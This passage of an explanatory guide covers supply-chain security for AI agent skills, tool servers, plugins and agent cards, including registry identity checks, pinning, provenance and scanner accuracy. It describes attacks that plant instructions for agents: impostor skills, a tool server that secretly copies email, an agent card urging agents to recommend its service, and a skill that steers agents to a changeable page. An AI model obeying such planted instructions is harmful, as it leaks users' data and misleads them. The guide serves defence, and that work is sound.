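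By then skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) called them downloads in its headline, but they don't measure victims or even users. The site counts installs, and Zenity added up the counters of all the skills in the family, so one person can be counted many times. Someone who installed six of the skills on two computers would have added twelve to the total. The family had six skills on the trending list on July 11. Individual counters later came close to 300,000, and six counters of that size add up to roughly 1.7 million.

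An install also doesn't mean that the malware ran. The attacker put the harmful instructions in a separate setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only when Paperclip itself needed installing. Few of the installs can have been of the clean version, though, since the six skills showed only 46,600 installs in total on the day they turned malicious. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The install count mainly shows that an impostor's listing can look very popular, so popularity is weak evidence of who published something.

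The same attacker put two packages on PyPI that month. Outside researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. PyPI has had many years to attract people who watch new uploads, and skill catalogs probably haven't had time to draw the same scrutiny.

### When publishers choose their own names

Amazon's catalog of skills for its Alexa voice assistant had a simpler version of this problem years earlier. For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from seven national Alexa stores. They also tested the publishing process and found that a developer could publish under any name, including that of a well-known company, so the name on a skill's page did not confirm who had published it.

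Users had little else to identify a skill by. In the US store, the team found 9,948 skills that shared their spoken name with at least one other skill, so a person could ask for one and get another. Alexa skills ran on their developers' servers and had no access to a user's files, which limited the damage they could do. A false publisher name is more serious on a skill that runs on the user's laptop.

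### How a registry proves control of a name

The official MCP Registry avoids the Alexa problem by tying each name to an account or domain that the publisher has proved it controls. For a GitHub account, the Model Context Protocol project describes a login that works like this:

1. The publisher starts the registry's publishing tool, which displays a web address and a short code.
2. The publisher opens the address, signs in to GitHub and enters the code.
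3. GitHub tells the registry which account approved the login.
4. The registry lets that user publish under `io.github.username/` and the matching names of any organization whose ownership it can confirm.

Any member of an organization used to be able to publish under its name or overwrite servers already listed there, but the registry now requires the Owner role. The ordinary login can't currently confirm that role, so organizations have to publish through GitHub's automation service or with a specially created access token.

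Domains need a different proof:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. The publisher places the public key in the domain's DNS records, the settings that tell other computers where to find the domain. Only someone who controls the domain can normally change them. A file at a fixed address on the website works too.
3. At login, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key.
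4. The registry fetches the public key from the domain, checks the signature and permits names that begin with the reversed domain, such as `com.example/`.

For most kinds of package, the registry then checks that the package belongs with the entry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must include the server's registry name in its settings file, and a PyPI package must include it in its description. Only the package's owner can add the name, so a publisher can't list someone else's package as their own. However, they can still copy the code into a new package and add the name there.

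These checks establish only that whoever logged in controlled the account or domain at the time, so lookalike names can still pass. The Paperclip attacker owned the getpaperclipai organization and the similar domain, and could have passed both procedures without deception. The proof helps only a deployer who already knows the right name. The safest way to learn it is from the maker's website or documentation, since a registry search may show the impostor first.

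Someone else can also gain control of a publisher's name by buying its expired domain or stealing its key. The Model Context Protocol project tells publishers to delete old keys from their DNS records, because the registry accepts any valid key listed there. The project also warns that anyone with a token for an organization can publish and overwrite any server under that organization's name. Shai-Hulud took the same kind of access from npm maintainers.

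### npm's trusted publishing and its flaw

npm's answer to stolen tokens is trusted publishing, in which the publisher stores no long-lived secret. It ties a package to the place that builds it:

1. On npm's website, the package's owner names the GitHub repository and the workflow, a file of automated build steps, that may publish new versions.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed statement that says which repository and workflow it belongs to. The statement expires quickly.
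3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the owner's settings.
4. If they match, npm accepts the release. For a public package built from a public repository, it also records provenance that anyone can look up.

Under this arrangement, a worm that searches a maintainer's laptop finds no npm token to steal. But the comparison in the third step has to identify the right repository, and until October 2026 it could identify the wrong one. Bloom Security discovered that npm tied its trust to a repository's name rather than to the permanent ID that GitHub gives each repository. GitHub names can become available again when their owners abandon them. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed such a name could publish new versions of the packages that still trusted it, without stealing a password. npm's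 own check would have approved the release.

Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million combined downloads. Neither figure measures actual hijackings. If the total is close to 10 million, the average is under 7,000 downloads per package, so many of the packages were probably little used. According to Adebayo, Bloom blocked a customer's agent as it tried to install one of them, and GitHub fixed the problem on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

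GitHub now also makes a setting expire if nobody publishes successfully with it within 48 hours of its creation, according to Smith's *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (2026). The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) connects this limit to the reclaimed names. The limit is a sensible precaution because a forgotten setting could otherwise stay active for years until a stranger took over the name in it.

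Trusted publishing can work as designed and still deliver malware. In September 2026, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package that carried valid provenance from trusted publishing (Mascellino 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

PyPI offers a similar system, and the Paperclip attacker used it. Zenity found that one of the two PyPI packages had harmless public source code, but the workflow did not use that code. It fetched and published a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. PyPI could correctly confirm which repository had sent the package, but a deployer would have been wrong to infer that the package matched the public source code.

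### Signed agent cards

Agents that run as services on other people's computers identify themselves differently. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an operator publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, description, skills, web address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card to decide whether to hand over a task, often without a person looking at it.

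The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that these cards "MAY be digitally signed" and recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) found that signing was still optional in the specification as of November 2. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, developers using the AG2 agent framework must turn on signing and verification separately. A signed card may therefore reach a client that never checks it. It is unclear how many operators sign their cards.

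A signature covers everything in the card except the signature field and fields left at certain default values. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order, so that the signer and the verifier use the same text. If someone later changes the web address or removes a login requirement, verification fails.

To verify a card, though, a client needs the signer's public key, and the card may say where to find it. An impostor can copy a trusted agent's card, change the address, sign the result with a new key and point to that key, and the signature will be valid. A client can avoid this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which A2A Protocol permits but doesn't require. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects a card's integrity, and that the deployer must decide separately whether to trust the organization behind the key. *AI Identity*,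 a review of identity standards by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), rates A2A as only a partial solution, partly because its signatures cover integrity alone.

A signature from the right organization still doesn't make the card's claims true. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers, judging the cards by their text alone, rated 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card's description said that its service, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. This was meant to sway any agent that read it. If the operator had signed the card, the signature would have protected that claim from alteration along with the rest of the text.

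The signature doesn't cover the agent behind the card either. The operator can replace the model, its instructions or the whole program at the listed address, and the old signature remains valid as long as the card's text stays the same.

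## Fixing the exact version and noticing changes

After confirming the publisher, a deployer has to identify and pin the exact version of a component before testing it. A component can keep the same name through dozens of releases, and the results of a scan or test hold only for the files examined. If a reviewer reads the dice skill on Monday and the publisher adds a line on Tuesday, anyone who installs it on Wednesday gets a version that nobody has reviewed.

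*Pinning* means fixing an installation to one exact version. A pin can point to a version label, a Git commit or a hash of the files, and these give different guarantees.

### Labels, commits and hashes

Claude Code users can choose whether to fix the version of Apache Magpie, a collection of 70 skills for open-source maintainers. Adding `apache/magpie` as a marketplace follows the project's main branch, so users get whatever is there at the next update, while adding `apache/magpie@0.2.0` keeps them on that release.

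The label 0.2.0 is a Git tag, a name that a project attaches to one state of its code. Tags are easy to read, but anyone with enough access to the repository can move one to different code. An attacker did this in March 2025 with tj-actions/changed-files, an automation component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used. Projects set to use an older version ran malicious code instead. Red Hat advises plugin maintainers to turn on tag protection, which prevents such moves, but deployers usually can't tell whether a maintainer has done so. Version numbers on npm are more reliable because npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a number for the same package.

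Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the files and from details such as the date and the preceding commit. Any change to a file produces a new commit with a new identifier, so nobody can point an existing identifier at different files, as they can with a tag. GitHub's *CLI plugin reference* describes plugin catalogs in which each entry can give a tag or branch, a full commit identifier, or both.

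The catalog's maintainer decides whether to include a pin, and many deployers may not get one. Red Hat's August 2026 claim that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning at all seems too broad, given Magpie's instructions, but it is probably fair for plugins whose catalogs follow the default branch.

A commit identifies source code, which isn't always what a deployer installs. Agents often copy skills straight from a repository, in which case the commit also identifies the installed files. A tool server on npm is usually a package that the publisher built from the source, possibly with files added or left out, and only a hash of the package itself fixes its contents. npm's lock file records such a hash for every package in an installation, including dependencies, and the installer stops if a download doesn't match. Someone who pins a tool server without a lock file can still receive new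 versions of its dependencies.

Adding a pin can change the code. *Making pinned GitHub Actions an enforceable rule*, by the developer Clermont (2026), describes a tool that replaces labels like `v4` with commit identifiers. The tool looks up the latest v4 release, which may be slightly newer than the version the team was using. Any earlier review would then apply to different code.

### What signed provenance proves

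Signed provenance records how a package was produced, which a hash alone can't show. One record often relies on three open projects, Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA, each of which does a different job.

The signer, which can be a person or an automated build service, uses Sigstore to sign the statement. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and the signer signs with a temporary key and then discards it. A deployer can later use Sigstore's public log, Rekor, to check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, and can confirm that the certificate names the expected identity.

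in-toto supplies the format of the statement, which names a file by its hash and attaches a claim about it. It can also cover a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, such as fetching the code, testing it and packaging it, and specifies who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and the files that came out. The deployer's software then checks that the right people signed and that each step began with the files the previous step produced. If someone swapped a file between two steps, the records would no longer fit together.

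SLSA defines levels of confidence in the build:

- **Build Level 1** requires provenance to exist, but it can be unsigned, so a publisher could easily falsify it.
- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance.
- **Build Level 3** also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach, so that a publisher who controls the build steps can't forge the record.

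Suppose a dice-rolling tool server is on npm with Level 3 provenance. A deployer can establish which build service made this exact package, and which workflow it ran on which commit. They still have to check that the repository is the one they expected, because an impostor can produce valid provenance for a package built from their own repository. Someone also has to read the workflow, since a workflow can ignore the public source, as the Paperclip attacker's did.

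npm and PyPI both support provenance signed through Sigstore, as Red Hat points out, but this helps less with skills that agents copy directly from a repository, because there is no build to describe.

#### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a compression program found on nearly all Linux systems. In February 2024 one of its maintainers, who had spent more than two years earning that position, released a version with a backdoor. Part of the malicious material was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. A reviewer who read the public source would have missed that script. A signature check would have passed as well, because the maintainer really had signed the archive.

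Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on March 29 after investigating logins that took about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems.

Provenance from a build service would have made this attack harder. Because the archive did not match the public source, the maintainer would have had to add the missing script to the repository or persuade deployers to accept a release without provenance. But the maintainer was allowed to change the repository, and nobody had objected to the disguised test files already in it. With the script there too, reviewers could have found the whole backdoor, but only if they inspected the files.

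### Verifying a signed skill folder

Since many skills have no build step, the natural thing to sign is the whole folder. NVIDIA uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, which it also uses for AI models. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a check that a deployer can carry out as follows:

1. Confirm that the skill's folder contains `skill.oms.sig`, the file that holds the signature.
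2. Download NVIDIA's certificate, which is needed to confirm that the signature comes from NVIDIA.
3. Install a program that can read the format, such as `model-signing`.
4. Run the program on the final installed folder, giving it the locations of the signature and the certificate.
5. Read the skill card and scan report before enabling the skill.
6. Repeat the check after any local change.

The signature covers everything in the folder except the signature file itself. If someone has edited SKILL.md or a script, its hash no longer matches and verification fails. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that in the equivalent check for models, any mismatch ends the command with an error. An automated installation can therefore stop without a person reading the result.

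An added file is a less obvious problem, because all the signed files still match. Suppose someone adds a new file, notes.md, to a signed folder. Under the strict check, which NVIDIA prefers for production releases, verification should fail because the signature doesn't cover that file. NVIDIA also documents an `--ignore-unsigned-files` option for organizations that deliberately permit additions, which would let the check pass. The option is risky for skills because an agent may open notes.md and follow any instructions in it.

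NVIDIA instructs deployers to download the certificate from the company's skills repository on GitHub. An attacker who took over that repository might be able to replace the certificate along with the skills, so keeping a trusted copy is safer than downloading the certificate again for every check.

The signature also protects any test results in the folder from later changes, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

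### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 someone unconnected with the company published an npm package called postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Koi, which exposed it that September, the package's first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

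A thorough test of version 1.0.15 would have correctly found a working email tool, but that result would have been useless to anyone whose agent fetched the newest version each time it started. Checking the version number or hash would not have shown that 1.0.16 was suspicious, because the publisher had released it normally and npm delivered exactly what the publisher had uploaded.

Pinning an earlier version would have kept the change out. Comparing the two releases before updating would probably also have exposed it, because there was very little new code to review. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers that already had it.

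### Plugin4Shell

A pin also depends on the software that enforces it. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, none of them confirmed that an installed plugin matched its pin. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to work. Even deployers who had reviewed a plugin and pinned the reviewed commit were exposed.

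Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27 and found the following:

| Product | Fixed version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17; the release notes don't mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check; AIR verified it on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No changelog entry describes such a check |
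| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

Constantin (2026) reported the same status in *Plugin4Shell* on September 21. Microsoft may have fixed Copilot since then. An October copy of GitHub's plugin reference described installs pinned to a commit as immune to moved tags and branches. That claim was too strong if Copilot still had the flaw.

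AIR benefits if the flaw looks serious, because it sells its own plugin marketplace and filter and says in its post that customers using them were not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the problem was real. AIR also argues that catalogs can't fully solve it, because the agent on the user's computer turns a pin into installed files. Claude Code and Codex users can fix the problem by updating the agent. A Copilot user without a fix can at least limit who may add plugin sources and find out who controls the repositories behind existing pins, as Digital Matters recommends.

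### What a pin cannot cover

Even an agent that enforces pins correctly can only check the files it installs. A skill can direct the agent to read a web page, and the page's owner can change it at any time.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that AIR ran in June 2026 with a skill it had designed to be harmless. AIR distributed the skill through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram ad. The skill's files contained no malicious code but referred agents to an outside page. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the page. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

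The test collected only users' email addresses. AIR's September post overstates this by describing it as seizing control of the agents, although a malicious page could have asked for much more.

Tool servers that run on their publishers' computers create a similar gap. Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained* describes the company's plugin for Context7, a service that gives agents documentation for programming libraries. The plugin's settings file contains the address of one server, which Upstash runs. Pinning the plugin fixes that address, but Upstash can still change the server's program and the text it returns. This is normal for a documentation service, whose content has to change often, but it means a deployer's test shows only how the server behaved on the day of the test.

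Deployers can detect some changes to a hosted server from outside. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, a tool that stored hashes of the tool descriptions a server sent and warned users if they changed. This can catch a server that starts sending the model new instructions through its descriptions, but not one that keeps its descriptions and starts misusing the data it receives, which is roughly what postmark-mcp did. If the publisher also releases the server's code, a deployer can avoid much of the problem by running a pinned copy.

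### Security fixes, automatic updates and waiting periods

Pinning blocks security fixes as well as harmful updates. Clermont runs a weekly check on pinned automation components because someone may report a vulnerability in a component that hasn't changed for months. Users of agent components may need such checks even more, since neither the official MCP Registry nor ClawHub handles ordinary vulnerabilities in the components it lists. A deployer who has pinned a vulnerable version may therefore not learn about the vulnerability unless they follow the publisher's repository.

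Automatic updates can replace a version that has been checked with one that hasn't. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, writes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, and recommends turning this off wherever the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent updates plugins from its built-in catalog at the start of each session in a trusted folder, but updates those from other catalogs automatically only if the user or an administrator has turned this on. A setting in a project's repository can't turn it on, so a downloaded project can't change how the user's plugins update.

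The case for updating promptly is stronger for the agent itself. Anthropic released its Plugin4Shell fix in June, in a version whose notes covered connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed. A deployer who waited for a security reason to update would not have had one until AIR disclosed the flaw three months later.

A waiting period is a compromise in which the installer ignores any release younger than a set age, in the hope that someone else will discover a malicious one first. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, added such a setting in September 2025. Two months later William Woodruff, a security engineer, looked at ten software supply chain attacks and found that eight had been open to exploitation for less than a week. This supports a wait of about seven days, although ten well-known attacks are a small sample that can't include undiscovered ones.

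Waiting would be less effective if everyone did it, but it would still help, because security companies inspect new packages whether or not ordinary users have installed them. How well it works depends on how closely people watch the registry. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages, but a seven-day wait would have let through the same attacker's skills, which stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, and the xz backdoor, which lasted almost five weeks.

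Waiting periods are also harder to apply to components that come straight from Git. npm records when it received a release, but Git lets whoever makes a commit choose its date, so a marketplace would have to keep its own record of when each commit first appeared.

For packages on npm and PyPI, pinning a version and waiting briefly before updating, with an exception for urgent security fixes, looks better than either extreme. Waiting helps less with skills because fewer people seem to be watching them. Deployers of skills gain more from reading what changed, which is often only a few lines of text, and repeating their tests before they move the pin.

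### Versions and integrity in Agent Plugins 1.0

Agent Plugins 1.0, published on August 6, 2026, is a common package format for skills and tool-server settings. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it, and Google has since joined the steering committee. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced general availability in those products six days after the format was published.

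A plugin in this format has a file called plugin.json, in which the publisher must give the plugin's name and the version of the format. The plugin's own version is optional. Agents can use it to check for updates, but nothing in the file ties it to the plugin's contents, so a publisher could change a skill without changing the version.

The file may contain ten top-level fields, none of which holds a hash or signature. If a publisher adds one, agents must report the unknown field and ignore it. The omission is deliberate. Kirschner (2026), one of the format's maintainers, writes in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that each agent product remains responsible for installation, updates, publisher identity, provenance and signatures. A vendor can store its own integrity data in a section reserved for extensions, but other vendors' agents will ignore it. GitHub's reference also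 recognizes version 1.1.0 of the format, and the fields it lists still include no hash or signature.

The format does help in one way, by preventing a plugin from presenting a file from elsewhere on the computer as part of its package. Any plugin file that an agent loads must be inside the plugin's folder, even if the agent reaches it through a link. The specification notes that this rule doesn't sandbox the programs that the plugin starts.

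Those programs can also come from outside the folder. A plugin can start its tool server by naming a program already on the computer, and if that program is a package runner such as npx, it may download the server's latest version. The specification also gives each plugin a separate data folder that survives updates, with installed dependencies and generated code as suggested uses. A deployer who hashes only the plugin's own folder would miss changes to these outside programs or to the data folder.

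Apache Magpie deals with the missing signature by keeping its signed source release as the official copy and treating marketplace plugins as a convenience. It also tries to notify Claude Code users of updates by running a small command at the start of each session. The command compares the installed version number with the last one it recorded and prompts the user if they differ. It would not detect changes to files if the version number stayed the same. VS Code, Cursor and Kiro users get no prompt because the common format can't include such a command.

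## Reading a scan result

Once a deployer has pinned a component to an exact version, the quickest check on its contents is a *scan*, an automated inspection that doesn't run the files. Some catalogs show scan results next to each skill, and deployers can run several of the same scanners themselves. The version in the scan report has to match the pinned one.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a scan result. In a May 2026 snapshot of ClawHub, at least one of three scanners flagged more than half of all skills, while the registry judged about one in 330 to be malicious.

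### Three kinds of scanner

Malware-reputation services such as VirusTotal compare a component's files, and the web addresses in them, with those that security companies already know to be harmful. This works well when attackers reuse known malware, but it is little help in judging a new instruction written in plain English or a skill that requests more access than it needs.

Pattern scanning, also called static analysis, searches code and text for things that are often dangerous, such as a command that deletes files, a password written into a script or a download from an untrusted source. It is fast and cheap to run, and it gives the same result every time. But its rules don't account for a skill's purpose, and it misses anything the rule writers didn't anticipate.

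The third kind uses a language model to check whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines this with pattern rules. A model can detect a harmful request in wording that no rule covers, but the result depends on which model is used, and the text under review can mislead the model.

Suppose someone adds a sentence to the dice skill that tells the agent to send the user's notes to an outside address after each roll. VirusTotal would probably find nothing, because the file contains no known malware. A pattern scanner would catch the sentence only if it matched a rule. A language model would probably flag it, because rolling dice doesn't require the user's notes.

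Some skills are difficult for all three because no single file reveals that they are malicious. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill whose instructions, settings file and script each looked plausible. A reader had to follow the data through all of them to see that the skill sent the user's cloud credentials to an outside server.

Yang and colleagues measured how much difference a language model makes. They tested six scanners, including four that registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The ranges below cover three language models.

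| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, rules only | False alarms, rules only | Malicious skills caught, with a language model | False alarms, with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 7.4% | 0% | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 36.1% | 12.0% | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | 52.0% | 17.3% | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
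| Tencent's A.I.G. | – | – | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | – | – | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

A "malicious" result from ClawHub's own engine is strong evidence that a skill is harmful, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it is safe. Language models improved detection most for skills whose harmful content was in prose. In one collection of such skills, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with a language model.

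These rates depend heavily on the test collection. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillSpector's rules caught 86.7% of the malicious skills in a collection written mostly by researchers, but only 15.9% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found in real registries. Researchers' examples tend to repeat a limited set of attacks, which makes them easier to cover with rules. Labeling may also explain part of the gap, because Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and agreed with the malicious label for only 95.

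### How often ClawHub's scanners agreed

In ClawHub Security Signals, Koc and colleagues compared all three kinds of scanner on the latest versions of 67,453 public skills. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. A missing or failed result counted as no flag.

SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills (48.7%), VirusTotal 5,225 (7.7%) and ClawHub's static analysis 4,434 (6.6%). Altogether, 35,600 skills had at least one flag, and 81.9% of those had a flag from only one scanner. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three. Similarly, *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh and found only 33 that all five had flagged.

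Raw agreement can hide how little two scanners have in common. VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer, flag or no flag, on 87.4% of ClawHub's skills. This sounds high, but both left most skills unflagged, so they would have agreed on 86.7% even if each had picked its skills at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

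Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated scanners would both flag a skill, plus the probability that neither would. For VirusTotal and static analysis, the calculation is:

- Chance agreement: 0.0775 × 0.0657 + 0.9225 × 0.9343 = 0.8670
- Kappa: (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa between VirusTotal and SkillSpector was 0.045. The highest for any pair was 0.082, between static analysis and SkillSpector.

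That last figure understates how much SkillSpector and static analysis agree, because kappa can't get very high when one scanner flags far more than the other. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, their kappa would have been only about 0.14. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of skills overall. This limit doesn't explain the low agreement between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

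Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialize. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that the registry rated suspicious but only 6.8% of those it rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and 72.8%, respectively. Specialization makes sense given what each tool inspects, but SkillSpector's 6.8% is weak evidence for it because SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 skills rated malicious, and it flagged all 14.

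### What a flag was worth

The same study can be used to estimate how much a scan result should change a deployer's mind about a skill. If we assume for now that the registry's verdicts were correct, exactly 206 skills were malicious.

| Scan result | Skills | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 | 2.9% |
| Flag from static analysis | 4,434 | 26 | 0.59% |
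| Flag from SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 | 0.04% |
| No flag from any scanner | 31,853 | 50 | 0.16% |
| All skills | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. But a deployer who concluded that a flagged skill was malicious would have been wrong about 97% of the time, because the registry rated 3,228 of the flagged skills suspicious and 1,847 clean. Still, a flagged skill was about nine times as likely to be malicious as the average skill.

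A skill that none of the three scanners flagged had a 0.16% chance of being malicious, or about one in 640. That is roughly half the average for the registry, so a clean result removed only about half the risk.

The missing results explain the SkillSpector row much better than the literal reading, which is that a warning from that scanner is a good sign. They may also distort the no-flag row.

Most flags on skills in public registries are false alarms, mainly because malicious skills are rare. The best performer in Yang and colleagues' tests caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If 300 of 100,000 skills were malicious, it would catch 279 of them and wrongly flag nearly 6,300 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

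Combining scanners by a simple rule doesn't reliably separate malicious skills from safe ones. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flagged would have ruled out more than half of ClawHub and still let through 50 malicious skills. Rejecting only those that all three scanners flagged would have stopped at most 14 malicious skills.

### Why the verdicts are not ground truth

The calculation above treats the registry's verdicts as correct, but they were ClawScan's automated decisions. Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels, meaning useful but not confirmed by a person. The snapshot includes some skills that people had independently verified as malicious, but the team has not released those labels.

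The verdicts also depend partly on the scanners they are used to judge, because ClawScan had all three scanners' results as input. If VirusTotal wrongly reported malware and ClawScan gave the same verdict, the skill counted as one that VirusTotal had correctly caught. The 206 also leave out any malicious skill that both the scanners and ClawScan missed. VirusTotal's 73% catch rate is therefore probably too high, and the 0.16% risk for unflagged skills is probably too low.

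Still, ClawScan rated 50 skills malicious that none of the scanners had flagged, so it didn't simply repeat their results. The figures on how often the scanners agreed with each other don't depend on ClawScan's verdicts.

A skill can also be rated "malicious" without being dangerous to the person who installs it. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around bot detection, which a registry may reasonably ban even if the user is safe. It rated a TV remote-control skill from a known OpenClaw maintainer "suspicious" because the skill didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

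*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) checked ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. Two reviewers with security experience labeled 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then discussed their disagreements. They judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that deserved human review, a much lower bar than being malicious.

By that standard, the language-model scanner found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. When the scanners raised a flag, the reviewers agreed with it between 51% and 75% of the time. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% deserved a flag. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. The results still suggest that many unflagged skills contain something a careful deployer would want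 to know about.

### Looking at the findings behind a verdict

Scan reports usually list individual findings, which are often more informative to a deployer than the overall verdict. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how logging in normally works. When a finding concerns a key, the deployer mainly needs to know where the key is sent.

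Other false alarms came from ordinary installation commands, code that no outsider could exploit, and wording that resembled an attempt to take over the agent. About 6% arose because the scanner couldn't fully inspect the skill. Such an alarm means that part of the skill remains unchecked, but it doesn't show that the skill is malicious.

In *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher reviews its own scan report. Eleven skills in the collection had at least one critical finding, and eight of them listed a credential they needed. The publisher had already noted that scans regularly raise false alarms when a skill reads its own key and calls its own service. Publishers have an interest in explaining findings away, but readers can easily check this explanation against the files. The publisher also recorded a finding from a similar rule as genuine and fixed the problem.

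The number of findings is a poor guide to danger, because long, useful skills contain more for a scanner to flag. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) ran general malware scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. One scanner, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, averaged 11.7 alerts per benign skill and 6.3 per malicious one. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones.

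Low-severity findings deserve more attention than they usually get. Yang and colleagues recorded 1,243 cases in which a scanner that used a language model let through a skill labeled malicious. In about three quarters of them, the scanner had detected the harmful content but rated it too mild to block or classified it as harmless. Findings classified as harmless may never appear in the report, but those with a low rating usually do, and a deployer who reads only the verdict would miss them.

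### What searches found in scanned registries

Snyk examined ClawHub just before the registry's first scanning partnership. Its report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., February 5, 2026), found critical issues in 534 of the 3,984 skills scanned, or 13.4%. The team reviewed only some of the skills its scanner had flagged and confirmed that 76 were malicious, so that number is a minimum. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out.

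In Snyk's figures, some warnings are also much more informative than others. Its prompt-injection check flagged 2.6% of all ClawHub skills but 91% of the confirmed malicious ones. Its check for direct access to money flagged 8.7% of all skills and 10% of the malicious ones, so it hardly distinguished malicious skills from the rest. Snyk found the 76 malicious skills by reviewing ones its own scanner had flagged, so these figures can't measure how many the scanner missed.

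Later reports sometimes confuse security issues with attacks. *MALSKILLS* credits Snyk with documenting 1,467 malicious payloads, but that is the number of skills with security issues, many of which were carelessly written rather than malicious.

Wang and colleagues searched more widely, covering 150,108 skills from seven registries. Their tool, also called MALSKILLS, looks for sensitive operations across all of a skill's files and traces how data moves between them. It flagged 620 skills. Two researchers reviewed each one, with a third settling disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. About 90% of these stole data.

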